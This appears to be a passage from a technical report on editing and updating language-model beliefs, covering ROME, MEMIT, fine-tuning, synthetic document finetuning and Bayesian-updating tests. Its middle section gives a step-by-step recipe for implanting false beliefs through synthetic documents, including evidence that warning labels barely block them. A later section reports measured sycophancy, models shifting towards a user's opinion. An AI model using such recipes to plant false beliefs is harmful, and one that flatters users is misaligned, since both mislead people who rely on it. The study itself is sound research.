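Locate-and-edit methods assume that the best place to change a fact is where it is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by tracing 652 facts that GPT-J knew and using ROME to edit each one at a range of layers. Edits were generally no more successful in the layers where tracing found the fact. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at ROME's usual layer and near zero at most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

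Tracing often placed facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet the edits succeeded. Hase and colleagues suggest that because a transformer accumulates information layer by layer, a strong change at one layer can override what the others contribute. They still see some value in tracing, since it helped to identify the end of the subject's name as a good place to edit.

The original ROME experiments found that edits generalised best in the middle layers, where tracing effects were also strongest on average. This is consistent with the later result, because the middle layers may be a good place to edit most facts even if not every fact is stored there. If so, a successful edit doesn't guarantee that the old fact is gone.

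Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) checked this directly in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They trained a mask, a fixed pattern of weights to set to zero in the edited layer, to undo thousands of edits to different facts. They then applied the same mask to new edits, which involved the same ten relations but different facts. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10% of the edited matrix made the model rank its original answer above the edited one again in 82% of the new ROME edits. The mask had no information about these particular facts, so most of the old answers must still have been available elsewhere in the network. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress a fact without overwriting it. They trace the suppression to an unusually strong signal from the edited layer, which attention in later layers weights heavily.

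*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives a single example that fits this account. In the unedited model, the association between Elon Musk and South Africa first appeared at layer 39. After an edit changed his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24, so the new answer did not develop the way the old one had.

Corrections given in the context also suppress the old answer, as weight edits do. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) measured how much each part of GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B contributed to the old and new answers under ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and a method that states the new fact in the context. With all four methods, attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and feed-forward blocks together suppressed the old one. A model given a correction in its context still has the old fact in its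 weights too. A recoverable old answer matters more after a weight edit, because the edit is supposed to be a lasting correction.

### What the edit leaves out

The operator's request consists of three phrases. It includes no source, date or reason, although the choice between intervening and conditioning depends on them. The operator also cannot specify a credence. The search for $v_*$ raises the new object's probability regardless of how strong the evidence is. In tests by Holmov and colleagues, GPT-2 XL gave the original answers a mean probability of 0.045, and after ROME edits it gave the new ones 0.87. The water-damaged contract justified a credence of 0.9 in the bridge's new date, but an operator using ROME could not request that figure.

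The request doesn't list consequences either, and the formula tends to leave the outputs for all other keys unchanged. For example, a corrected model should be more likely to complete "A course of antibiotics can cure" with "stomach ulcers". But the subject's name does not appear before the answer, so the model doesn't produce its key and the edit can do little to change the completion. This is why ROME's edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits.

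The edit's effect is harder to predict for sentences that begin with the subject. The new value enters at the word "ulcers", before the model has read what follows, so the same vector is used for both "Stomach ulcers result mainly from" and "Stomach ulcers usually heal after". The search tested the vector only on the first of these and on the "is a" prompt, so later layers may or may not turn it into "antibiotics" for the second.

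Some edits do affect more than the edited sentence. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The edited model then wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. These details fit the new profession, but nothing supports them. Meng and colleagues warn that edited models will guess at such details even when the edit itself succeeds.

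Success on the edited sentence therefore doesn't show whether the edit revised the world model or only attached a strong new association to one name. The update is designed to do something close to overwriting, so in the bridge example, the fall in trust in the almanac would count as a side effect to minimise.

The same arithmetic would apply to a Scientist AI Predictor built as a transformer, and might cause a further problem. A corrected Predictor should give a high probability to infection as the cause of ulcers while still predicting that a 1965 textbook would list stress as the cause. ROME averages the subject's key over random preceding text so that the edit will work in any context. Unless the Predictor's data format gave facts and reported claims very different keys, an edit to "stomach ulcers" would probably change both predictions, making the Predictor worse at explaining the records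 it learned from.

### The standard scores

Researchers usually judge an edit by three scores, which Meng and colleagues defined for *CounterFact*, their dataset of 21,919 false facts. *Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. The *paraphrase* score applies the same test to reworded prompts. The *neighbourhood* score uses prompts about similar subjects that share the old object, and measures how often the model still gives that object the higher probability. For example, after an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

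| Method and model | Number of edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | one at a time | 100.0% (22.2%) | 96.4% (24.7%) | 75.4% (78.1%) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 | 98.9% (15.2%) | 88.6% (17.7%) | 73.7% (83.5%) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 98.9% (7.9%) | 94.2% (10.6%) | 67.9% (89.5%) |

Scores for the unedited models are in brackets. The rows use different models and numbers of edits, so they don't rank the methods.

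Efficacy is a weak measure on its own, because an edit passes whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the probabilities are only 0.02 and 0.01. Ordinary fine-tuning on each new fact gave GPT-J an efficacy of 100%, but its neighbourhood score fell to 10.3% because the model gave the new answer for other subjects as well. The paraphrase prompts, as Hase and colleagues note, keep the subject's exact wording. Since the subject's name triggers a ROME edit, a high paraphrase score shows that the edit still works when the rest of the sentence changes, but not that the model would recognise the subject under another name.

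The neighbourhood score covers only facts about other subjects, not other facts about the edited one. It is also higher when neighbouring beliefs stay the same, even if the edit should have changed them, so separate tests are needed to distinguish damage from changes that correctly follow from the edit.

AlphaEdit provably leaves the sampled outputs almost unchanged, but this guarantee doesn't cover neighbouring subjects outside the sample, and the method's neighbourhood score fell by more than 20 points. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same score for Llama 3 8B, 69.0%. In Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller and newer model, the score fell from 85.1% to 60.0%. They also note that the guarantee doesn't help if the method picks the wrong key for the subject, and they found that performance degraded after about 5,000 edits.

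*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, is more favourable and credits AlphaEdit and the newer CrispEdit with largely reducing the side effects of earlier methods. For AlphaEdit, the comparison with its predecessors supports this. In the same test on Llama 3 8B, MEMIT scored 51.6% for neighbourhood and only 65.7% for efficacy.

### Correcting real errors

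CounterFact tests insert falsehoods into models that mostly give the true answer. The experiment is clean because the model is unlikely to have given the false answer before the edit. But an operator correcting a model wants to replace a falsehood with a truth, and it isn't obvious which task is easier. A true correction may agree with other things the model has learned, but real errors often concern obscure subjects about which it has learned little.

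Some older datasets do use true facts, but models could already answer many of the questions. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that Llama 2 7B correctly answered 37% to 61% of the questions in three popular datasets before any edit. They built a test, HalluEditBench, from about 2,000 questions that each of three models had answered wrongly, so every model scored zero before editing. A form of fine-tuning that scored almost 100% on the older datasets corrected only about 60% of the errors in two of the models. MEMIT's score dropped similarly. ROME did better than MEMIT, and stating the new fact in the context did better than either.

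HalluEditBench also tests whether other facts about the edited subject stay the same. If an edit changes the name of OpenAI's chief scientist, for instance, the model should still name the same chief executive. After edits with ROME and MEMIT, fewer than 40% of such answers stayed the same in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. This is much worse than the neighbourhood scores suggest, but it is expected from the method's design, since the new value affects every question that mentions the subject first.

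In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe another source of inflated results. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, took the ones each model had got wrong, edited in the right answers, and scored the results as one would score any question-answering system. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring. Two methods that add separate memory modules lowered the average, scoring 1.2% and 21.6%. A corrected version of ROME scored 58.5%, and MEMIT scored 55.2%.

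Most of the gap came from the scoring. In the usual procedure, the model receives the question with no surrounding instructions and predicts each word of the answer after seeing the correct preceding words. Its output is cut off at the length of the correct answer, and partial matches earn credit. Yang and colleagues replaced these features one at a time on 3,000 questions, with the following results for ROME on Llama 3 8B.

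| Scoring procedure | Success |
|---|---|
| Usual procedure | 98.5% |
| Add task instructions to the prompt | 93.0% |
| Let the model continue from its own words | 85.1% |
| Have another model mark the answer right or wrong | 78.3% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% |

The last step made the largest difference, because edited models often produced the right words and then kept going. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Others kept repeating the answer. The 78.3% figure may be more relevant to an operator who wants to know whether the edit changed the model's preferred answer, while the 55.6% figure reflects what a user would experience.

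Yang and colleagues also applied their stricter scoring to CounterFact. ROME inserted CounterFact's falsehoods in 84% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, but under the same scoring it corrected only 56% to 69% of real errors. The gap may be due to the form of CounterFact's answers rather than their falsity. They come from a set of only 749 objects, which may be easier for a model to produce than the names and phrases that answer real questions. Either way, CounterFact results overstate how often ROME would correct a real mistake in these models.

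## Fine-tuning on the corrected fact

To fine-tune a model, an operator supplies text, and training adjusts the weights until the model predicts that text well. The operator doesn't have to find where the model stores a fact, or reduce the correction to a subject, a relation and an object. The text can be one sentence or tens of thousands of documents, and this choice largely determines which other beliefs change.

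### One sentence and its rewordings

The smallest version of fine-tuning takes a few training steps on the sentence "Stomach ulcers result mainly from infection". Training reduces the *loss*, $-\log p_\theta(x)$, where $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $x$. If the model gives "infection" a probability of 0.01, the loss on that word is 4.6, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. The loss depends only on the probability of the text, so training can lower it by teaching the model the claim, by making it memorise the wording, or by making "infection" more probable everywhere.

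On a fact-checking task, *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) found that fine-tuning a single layer changed the model's verdict on the trained statement and changed few others, but often failed to change its verdict on paraphrases. Fine-tuning every layer caused many errors on other statements.

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, repaired much of this by changing the training text. They computed the loss only on the new object, such as "infection", and not on the words before it. They added copies of each sentence with random text in front, which they call paraphrases although the sentence stays the same. They also trained on random facts that the edit should not change. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one at a time when they inserted 10,000 CounterFact falsehoods into GPT-J all at once.

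| Training text | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| The sentences alone | 79.6% | 58.5% | 36.8% |
| Loss on the object only | 97.1% | 62.1% | 34.7% |
| Copies with random text in front | 100.0% | 92.5% | 38.0% |
| Random unedited facts | 98.8% | 93.6% | 72.0% |
| MEMIT, for comparison | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

With all three changes, ordinary fine-tuning roughly matched MEMIT. Training only layers 3 to 5, which MEMIT also edits, raised the neighbourhood score to 80.2%. But the fine-tuned model produced worse text. A measure of its text's variety fell from 622 to 352, and recovered to 609 only when Gangadhar and Stratos added Wikipedia articles to the training data.

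For every edit, the full version trained the model on the new fact, 15 prefixed copies of it and 20 unedited facts. The unedited facts taught the model what to leave alone, which is why the neighbourhood score nearly doubled. None of the 36 sentences stated a consequence of the new fact, so the model was not taught what else to change.

### Training on what follows

Deductive closure training, which Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds the missing consequences. The operator gives a model a trusted statement, and the model writes further statements that follow from it or contradict it. The model then assesses which of these can be true together, and is fine-tuned on the ones it accepts. From the statement about infection, it might derive "Antibiotics can cure many stomach ulcers". Language models can often work out such a consequence when they reason in text, even if their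 immediate answers don't reflect it. The extra training is meant to make those immediate answers reflect it too.

The method depends on the beliefs it is supposed to correct. A model trained only on pre-1980 medical texts may have learned that no bacteria can live in stomach acid, and may therefore derive the wrong consequences from the new statement. Deduction also leaves out changes that are only probable, such as reduced trust in the almanac.

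### The recipe for synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) replaces the list of consequences with a large body of text from an imagined world where the claim is true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) studied it at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They wanted to implant false beliefs for safety purposes, such as replacing a model's knowledge of a hazardous subject with errors. Anthropic now also uses SDF, alongside other fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to train Claude to behave as intended.

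Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) refined the method on Llama 3.3 70B in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted one false claim at a time, such as "bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F" (the usual temperature is 350°F).

1. The operator prepares a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the claim is true, with background, supporting reasoning and likely consequences.
2. A language model lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
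3. It proposes specific documents of each type.
4. It writes them in full, at about 500 tokens each.
5. It criticises and revises each document.
6. The operator puts a short tag in front of every synthetic document and mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
7. The target model trains on the mixture with LoRA, and the loss ignores the tag.

The main experiments trained rank-64 LoRA corrections on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. Generating the 20 million tokens for one claim cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

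The description written in the first step lets the operator include information that a locate-and-edit request can't. Slocum and colleagues use it to settle questions such as whether a year would still last as long if gravity weakened with the cube of distance. For ulcers, the operator could explain that infection had always been the cause and that doctors had misread the evidence, which would be a case of conditioning. For the repainted bridge, the operator could give the date of the repainting and state that the almanac was right when printed, which would be an intervention.

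Wang and colleagues originally reported that the revision step greatly strengthened the implanted belief, but the benefit was smaller after they fixed a bug they found in June 2025. The model writing the first drafts had never received the world description, so some drafts contradicted it, and revision had been correcting them. Slocum and colleagues found that one round of revision helped and a second did not.

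A model trained only on documents about one subject starts to bring the subject up unprompted. One model that learned a false history of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. The web pages limit this side effect by training the model to write about other things, and the tag by training it to raise the subject only when the tag is present. Both measures reduced the unwanted mentions but did not eliminate them. Such mentions are also errors in a model meant to predict text, because they exaggerate how often people discuss the subject.

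Fine-tuning can work with fewer documents or a lower-rank LoRA. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and belief in the claim usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000. The standard SDF models in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) use 10,000 documents and a single pass. For plausible claims, several passes over a small set worked about as well as one pass over a large one. For one of the most implausible claims, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000, with the same amount of training, lowered agreement on open-ended questions from 80% to 50%. Even a rank-1 LoRA correction could hold a claim if training ran for ten passes.

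By 2026, other researchers using SDF to build test models had learned to read about five documents and correct the description before generating thousands. They also found that the models writing the documents repeated themselves. One collection contained the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times, until its makers listed phrases to avoid and supplied random names. A single pass over about 9,600 documents of 2,100 tokens each worked well, and in several experiments three passes over a third as many documents worked best. Some models stated the claim when questioned directly but did not use it in practical tasks. Leaving out the tag and the web pages made them use it more, but also made them mention it more often where it wasn't wanted. Training could also reduce general ability. Some models scored lower on standard benchmarks, and one large open model failed to end its answers properly 2% to 10%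 of the time, continuing into random text. An operator correcting one belief should therefore measure general ability before and after training.

### Which documents change a belief

To find out which properties of the documents matter, Slocum and colleagues began with documents that contradicted the world description in places, referred to the claim vaguely, and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as "[Name Here]". Claude then revised them with one goal at a time. Making the documents agree with the description strengthened the belief substantially, and so did stating the claim more directly. Making them more realistic helped much less.

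Another experiment varied the number of different prompts used to generate the documents, while keeping the total at 40,000. At the lowest setting, every document was a paraphrase of the world description. Paraphrases did about as well as varied documents on direct questions about the claim, but much worse on questions where the model had to apply the claim to something else. An operator who tested the model only with direct questions would therefore see no reason to generate varied documents.

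The format of the training text mattered somewhat. Synthetic documents did better than plain explanatory passages of the same total length. Synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant did as well as documents, but only when the model trained on the user's words as well as the assistant's.

The apparent credibility of the documents had almost no effect on the level of belief. Claude rewrote the finished set in three versions, one with real, well-known experts and institutions, one with invented but believable ones, and one with no names or affiliations. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

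Success also depended on how probable the claim was under the unedited model. Across 24 false claims, the log-probability that this model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. This pattern is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which a less probable claim needs more evidence, but gradient training would produce it without any weighing of evidence, because a lower starting probability takes more steps to raise.

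### Whether the training supplies evidence

SDF is a direct edit because the operator picks the claim and then has the documents written. The operator could run the same training on genuine trial reports, but would the model then respond to them as evidence?

For an ideal reasoner, a document's value as evidence depends on why it exists. Slocum and colleagues would have generated the cake documents whatever the right temperature was, so for someone who knew this the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the credence should not change. An honest operator's documents are stronger evidence. If the operator is 99 times more likely to commission documents blaming infection when infection is a main cause than when it is not, the credence in infection should rise from 0.10 to 0.92. The rise should be the same whether the operator orders one document or 40,000, because they all result from one decision.

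Next-word training has no such limit. Take a toy model with a single weight, $z$, which is the log-odds that a sentence about the cause of ulcers ends in "infection" instead of "stress". If $p$ is the corresponding probability, one training step on a sentence ending in "infection" gives

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \eta\,(1-p),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta=1$ and a starting probability of 0.10, one step raises $p$ to 0.21, and ten steps on the same sentence raise it to 0.87. Ten independent remarks, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would justify about the same rise, but a Bayesian who reread one remark ten times would stay at 0.14.

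Conflicting text leads to a similar result. If a share $f$ of the sentences end in "infection" and the rest in "stress", the average loss is

$$-f\log p-(1-f)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=f$. If nine sentences in ten blame infection, training moves $p$ towards 0.9, regardless of whether the nine report separate trials or copy one press release. An operator who fine-tunes on real evidence should therefore remove duplicates, since the number of copies affects the final credence.

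A real network is more flexible than this, because its predictions depend on context. It could learn that press releases give infection as the cause and old textbooks give stress, without either pattern determining how it answers a user. The loss doesn't specify how learning from documents carries over to answers, so this has to be tested.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models still learn false claims from documents labelled as false. They put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. The notices weakened belief in the most implausible claims but made little or no difference to the others, even though the models readily recognised the documents as untrustworthy when asked about them. Llama also rated the documents on most subjects as highly artificial before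 training, but learned the claims anyway. In a 2026 experiment with documents marked as fiction at the beginning and end, the trained models identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. A separately trained module that altered each weight update raised this to about 91%, even though the documents had no labels.

Slocum and colleagues found one instruction that blocked the belief. They trained a model on conversations in which it was told that the claims were false and that it must pretend they were true. When the instruction was removed, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary beliefs. The same instruction was less effective when placed at the top of documents.

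### Learning which sources to trust

A model can learn to treat sources differently, at least in a small experiment. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings. They then fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on questions and answers about these aliases, along with definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. One tag marked definitions that always matched the answers, so that if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answers described a queen, and the other marked definitions that never matched.

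In a second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, all of them correct, with no questions. Afterwards it answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. Training in the second stage did not encourage this distinction, and the model's loss was practically the same on both kinds of definition. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from later text, depending on the source.

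The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. It appeared in models with about 1 billion weights or more and grew with size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also reproduced it in other language models and in an image classifier. They think training on reliable definitions comes to push the weights in the same direction as training on the matching answers, so learning one also improves the other. Their measurements support this explanation, but they don't consider it complete.

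The result falls well short of Bayesian weighing. When definitions with the reliable tag were right 95% of the time, the model relied on the wrong ones, which the training answers contradicted, more than on correct definitions with the other tag. On direct questions about who an alias was, definitions with a completely new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain why. When they trained a model on new definitions that used "is" and "is not" in place of the tags, it learned the "is" statements better on questions about identity, but not on questions about attributes such as a person's country.

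Differences in the training data may explain why the source mattered in the alias experiment but famous institutions made no difference in SDF. In the alias experiment, thousands of answers showed that one tag predicted the truth and the other did not. The SDF documents all agreed with one another, so a model could predict them without learning whether a famous university is more reliable than an unknown one. Any preference for the university would have had to come from earlier training. The 40,000 consistent documents may also have raised belief so far that a small effect of credibility could no longer be detected. A better test would use far fewer documents and have trusted and untrusted sources disagree. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that their own finding still needs repeating on the kind of data that real language models learn from.

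These results are relevant to Hase and colleagues' doubt that models have learned any procedure for revising beliefs through weight updates, though they accept that if a model can hold coherent beliefs at all, some setting of its weights should combine the new claim with sensible changes to its other beliefs. A few training steps may not find that setting. SDF avoids relying on such a procedure for many of the changes, because the model that writes the documents works out much of what follows from the claim, and the target model learns the results as text. This would explain why varied documents help so much with related questions. It also means that the writing model's mistakes become training data, and that any consequence the documents don't mention, such as lower trust in the old textbooks, depends on the target model's own generalisation.

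A Scientist AI Predictor should respond very differently from Llama if the same 40,000 documents enter its dataset. Contextualization would record each document as the output of the operator's writing model, and the fact that somebody ordered them written would explain them all. The Predictor's credence should hardly change unless that person's record gave a reason to trust the order. An operator could still bypass this by training the finished network on the documents with ordinary next-word loss. That might well raise the credence as it does in Llama, but it would be a direct edit, which the safety bound does not cover.

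## Supplying evidence

An operator who wants the evidence to determine the credence can supply that evidence in three ways. The simplest is to put the trial reports in the context with the question. Retrieval automates this step by using a search program to pick the documents relevant to each question from the operator's store and add them to the context. If the predictor is trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the operator can also add the reports to its training data.

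| Procedure | What changes | What persists | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting evidence in the context | The network's activity for one query | Nothing, once the evidence leaves the context | Extra text to process with every query |
| Retrieving it from a store | The store, and the context of each query for which the search finds the document | The document, until somebody removes it | Searching, extra text, and upkeep of the store |
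| Adding it to the training data | The weights, after more training | The new credence, unless later training changes it | A training run, and tests for unwanted changes |

A correction supplied through retrieval is the easiest lasting kind to withdraw, because deleting one report removes it for every user. But the correction only applies when the search finds the report. A question about antibiotics and ulcers will probably bring up the trial report, but a question about whether a holiday would cure a banker's stomach pains may not, and the model will then answer from its uncorrected weights.

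An exact posterior would be the same whether the evidence was in the context or in the training data. If $D_n$ is the existing dataset and $E$ is the new trial, the credence in $H$ is $P_0(H\mid D_n,E)$ in both cases. The operator can test this by asking the question with the trial in the context before retraining, then without it after retraining. If the two credences differ, at least one of them is not the posterior. They may well differ in practice, because one report is a tiny share of the data and a short training run could leave many related answers unchanged.

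Researchers have trained small transformers to approximate Bayesian inference, but most experiments on updating use ordinary language models and put the evidence in the context window. These experiments' results also apply to retrieval, which supplies evidence the same way.

### Measuring the size of an update

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether models move their credences as far as their own likelihoods require. One of their subjects is a speaker's favourite novelist. A model gives the probability that the next words are "William Shakespeare" or "Jane Austen", then does so again after the sentence "I prefer reading social observers". In separate runs it gives the probability of that sentence after each author's name. For options $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, the expected and observed updates are

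$$\Delta_{\text{exp}}=\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)},\qquad \Delta_{\text{obs}}=\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}.$$

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between a model's actual belief updates and the updates Bayes' rule predicts. Across 6,460 cases from ten subjects, it ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion weights, and it rose steadily with model size.

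The updates were too small despite the high correlation. For each extra unit of log-odds that the likelihoods implied, the models moved by only 0.30 to 0.48. A trial with a likelihood ratio of 12 should raise the credence in infection from 0.10 to 0.57, but a model that made 0.48 of the required shift would reach only 0.27. Even in the best model, about a quarter of the updates went in the wrong direction.

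Imran and colleagues don't know why the models updated too little. The shortfall was greater when the evidence was improbable as text. Random error in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the relationship, so the real shortfall may be smaller. They tested only models trained to predict text, with no later training as assistants. The BCC measures consistency, not accuracy. A model that wrongly assigned the trial result the same probability under both theories of ulcers would be consistent if the trial left its beliefs unchanged.

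Another requirement, which involves no likelihoods, is that a Bayesian's expected credence after new evidence must equal the present credence. This is the martingale property. In the ulcer case, the trial has a 0.105 probability of succeeding, which would raise the credence to 0.57. Otherwise, the credence falls to 0.045. The weighted average is 0.10, the starting value. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models violated this property on simple synthetic data.

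Updating also gets worse over long interactions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the BCC to models playing games, using both stated beliefs and beliefs read from internal activity. The internal beliefs initially followed Bayes' rule more closely than the stated ones, but by the tenth round of simple games their BCC had fallen below half its initial value. An operator who supplies evidence early in a long conversation should therefore check the credence again later.

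### Reasoning before answering

Models do much better when they can reason in text before they answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) first checked whether models' probabilities for future events obeyed the basic rules of probability. Exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility should have probabilities that add up to 1, equivalent statements should get the same probability, and a film should not be more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than at least 90%. Probabilities that break any of these rules are open to a Dutch book.

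They tested ten scenarios for each rule on three models. When they asked the related questions in separate chats, violation rates exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of the 30. A model can keep its answers consistent when the earlier ones are in the context, but an operator who tests only in one chat will miss inconsistencies between answers to different users.

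Filbry and colleagues then tested updating in two tasks. In a game of twenty questions, they asked a model to identify an animal and compared its credences with those that followed from its own likelihoods. In ProteinWorld, the prompt described invented classes of protein and gave the prior and all the probabilities needed to calculate the exact posterior.

Without reasoning, all five models soon moved far from the correct posterior in both tasks. On average, they ended up giving the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program that chose its own questions or experiments did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior in the simpler version of ProteinWorld. In twenty questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers.

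A harder version of ProteinWorld had no simple formula for the posterior. The models identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one, so they either reported made-up results or used crude approximations. Given a Python tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation and closely matched the reference.

These results are encouraging for an operator who can state the likelihoods, as ProteinWorld does. Real trial reports rarely include the probability of their result if the theory were false, so the model has to estimate it, and any error in that estimate carries through to the credence even when the arithmetic is correct. To use the credence in another conversation, the operator has to save it or the reasoning behind it, and the form of the saved record matters.

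### Records and summaries

Two credences can be equal but rest on different amounts of evidence. Suppose someone initially considers every bias of a coin equally likely, then sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses. Their credence that the next toss will land heads is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which is 0.5 both after one head in two tosses and after 20 in 40. One more head raises the first credence to 0.6 but the second to only 0.512.

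Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used such coins to measure what they call the *weight* of a belief, the number of new observations it is worth. They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the results of 64 tosses, either as a full list or as a summary of the counts. They then added new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. For an ideal reasoner, the list and the summary would both be worth 64 tosses. For these models, the list was worth between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary between 9 and 151, depending on the model and the question. Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones.

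When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote down the old counts and added the new ones. The list and the summary were then each worth 58 to 67 tosses. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

An operator who fills a retrieval store with summaries may therefore make a correction much easier or harder to revise than the original evidence justifies, even if the model's current answer is the same. Keeping the original records and asking the model to reason from them is safer, though it requires more text per query.

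### Updating to please the user

A user's opinion can be evidence, so a model that shifts towards it is not necessarily flattering the user. To separate flattery from updating on evidence, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of each question. The first gave only neutral evidence. The second added that a named third party expected a certain outcome, and the third attributed the same opinion to the user. The questions asked how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, or whether a culture would accept it.

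In every model for which Atwell and colleagues report results, attributing the opinion to the user instead of a third person shifted the answer further towards it. The extra shift in log-odds was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.08 for GPT-4o mini and 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, equivalent to likelihood ratios of 1.07, 1.08 and 3.2. They attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. That is plausible when the prompt says nothing about either person's expertise, but a user who has seen the situation may know more than a stranger.

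They also asked each model for its prior and likelihoods, used Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior, and compared it with the model's answer. The user's opinion generally increased the error when the model had already moved too far and reduced it, though for a bad reason, when the model had moved too little. The calculated posterior leaves out the opinion itself, so even a justified response to an opinion counts as an error.

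Training on more consistent answers helped only partly. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the 600 of its own answers that were closest to Bayes' rule, with the same target whether or not the prompt included an opinion. The extra shift towards the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift towards a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so much of the deference had moved to other people. When they averaged five answers per question, the total shift increased after this training. Training the model instead to prefer the more Bayesian of two answers reduced the total shift under both ways of asking.

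They also studied how to correct a prior when the posterior is already on record. Changing only the prior made the models less consistent, but also multiplying the posterior odds by the same factor as the prior odds made them more consistent. For example, if the prior for infection should have been 0.20 instead of 0.10, its odds rise by a factor of 2.25, so the credence after one trial should rise from 0.57 to 0.75.

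### Training a model to update

Developers can train a model to respond better to evidence instead of correcting its individual credences. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the customer prefers. It has to infer from these choices how much the customer cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

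The task has at most 625 possible sets of preferences, so a program can act as an ideal reasoner by calculating the exact posterior and the best recommendation. Two copies of Gemma 2 9B were fine-tuned in the same way, one to give the ideal reasoner's recommendations and the other to give the customer's true choices. On new cases, the first agreed with the ideal reasoner 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model was near the chance level of 33%.

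Training on true answers probably did worse because the true choice in the early rounds often depends on preferences that nobody could yet infer, so the model learns little from it about what to conclude from limited evidence. The ideal reasoner's recommendation, by contrast, depends only on the evidence available at that point.

Agreement in behaviour doesn't show that the model reaches its answers through beliefs about the customer. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) gives a minimal example of two programs that store and report the same credence. Only one uses it to classify objects, so identical reports can come with different behaviour. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore ran several further tests on the models' internals.

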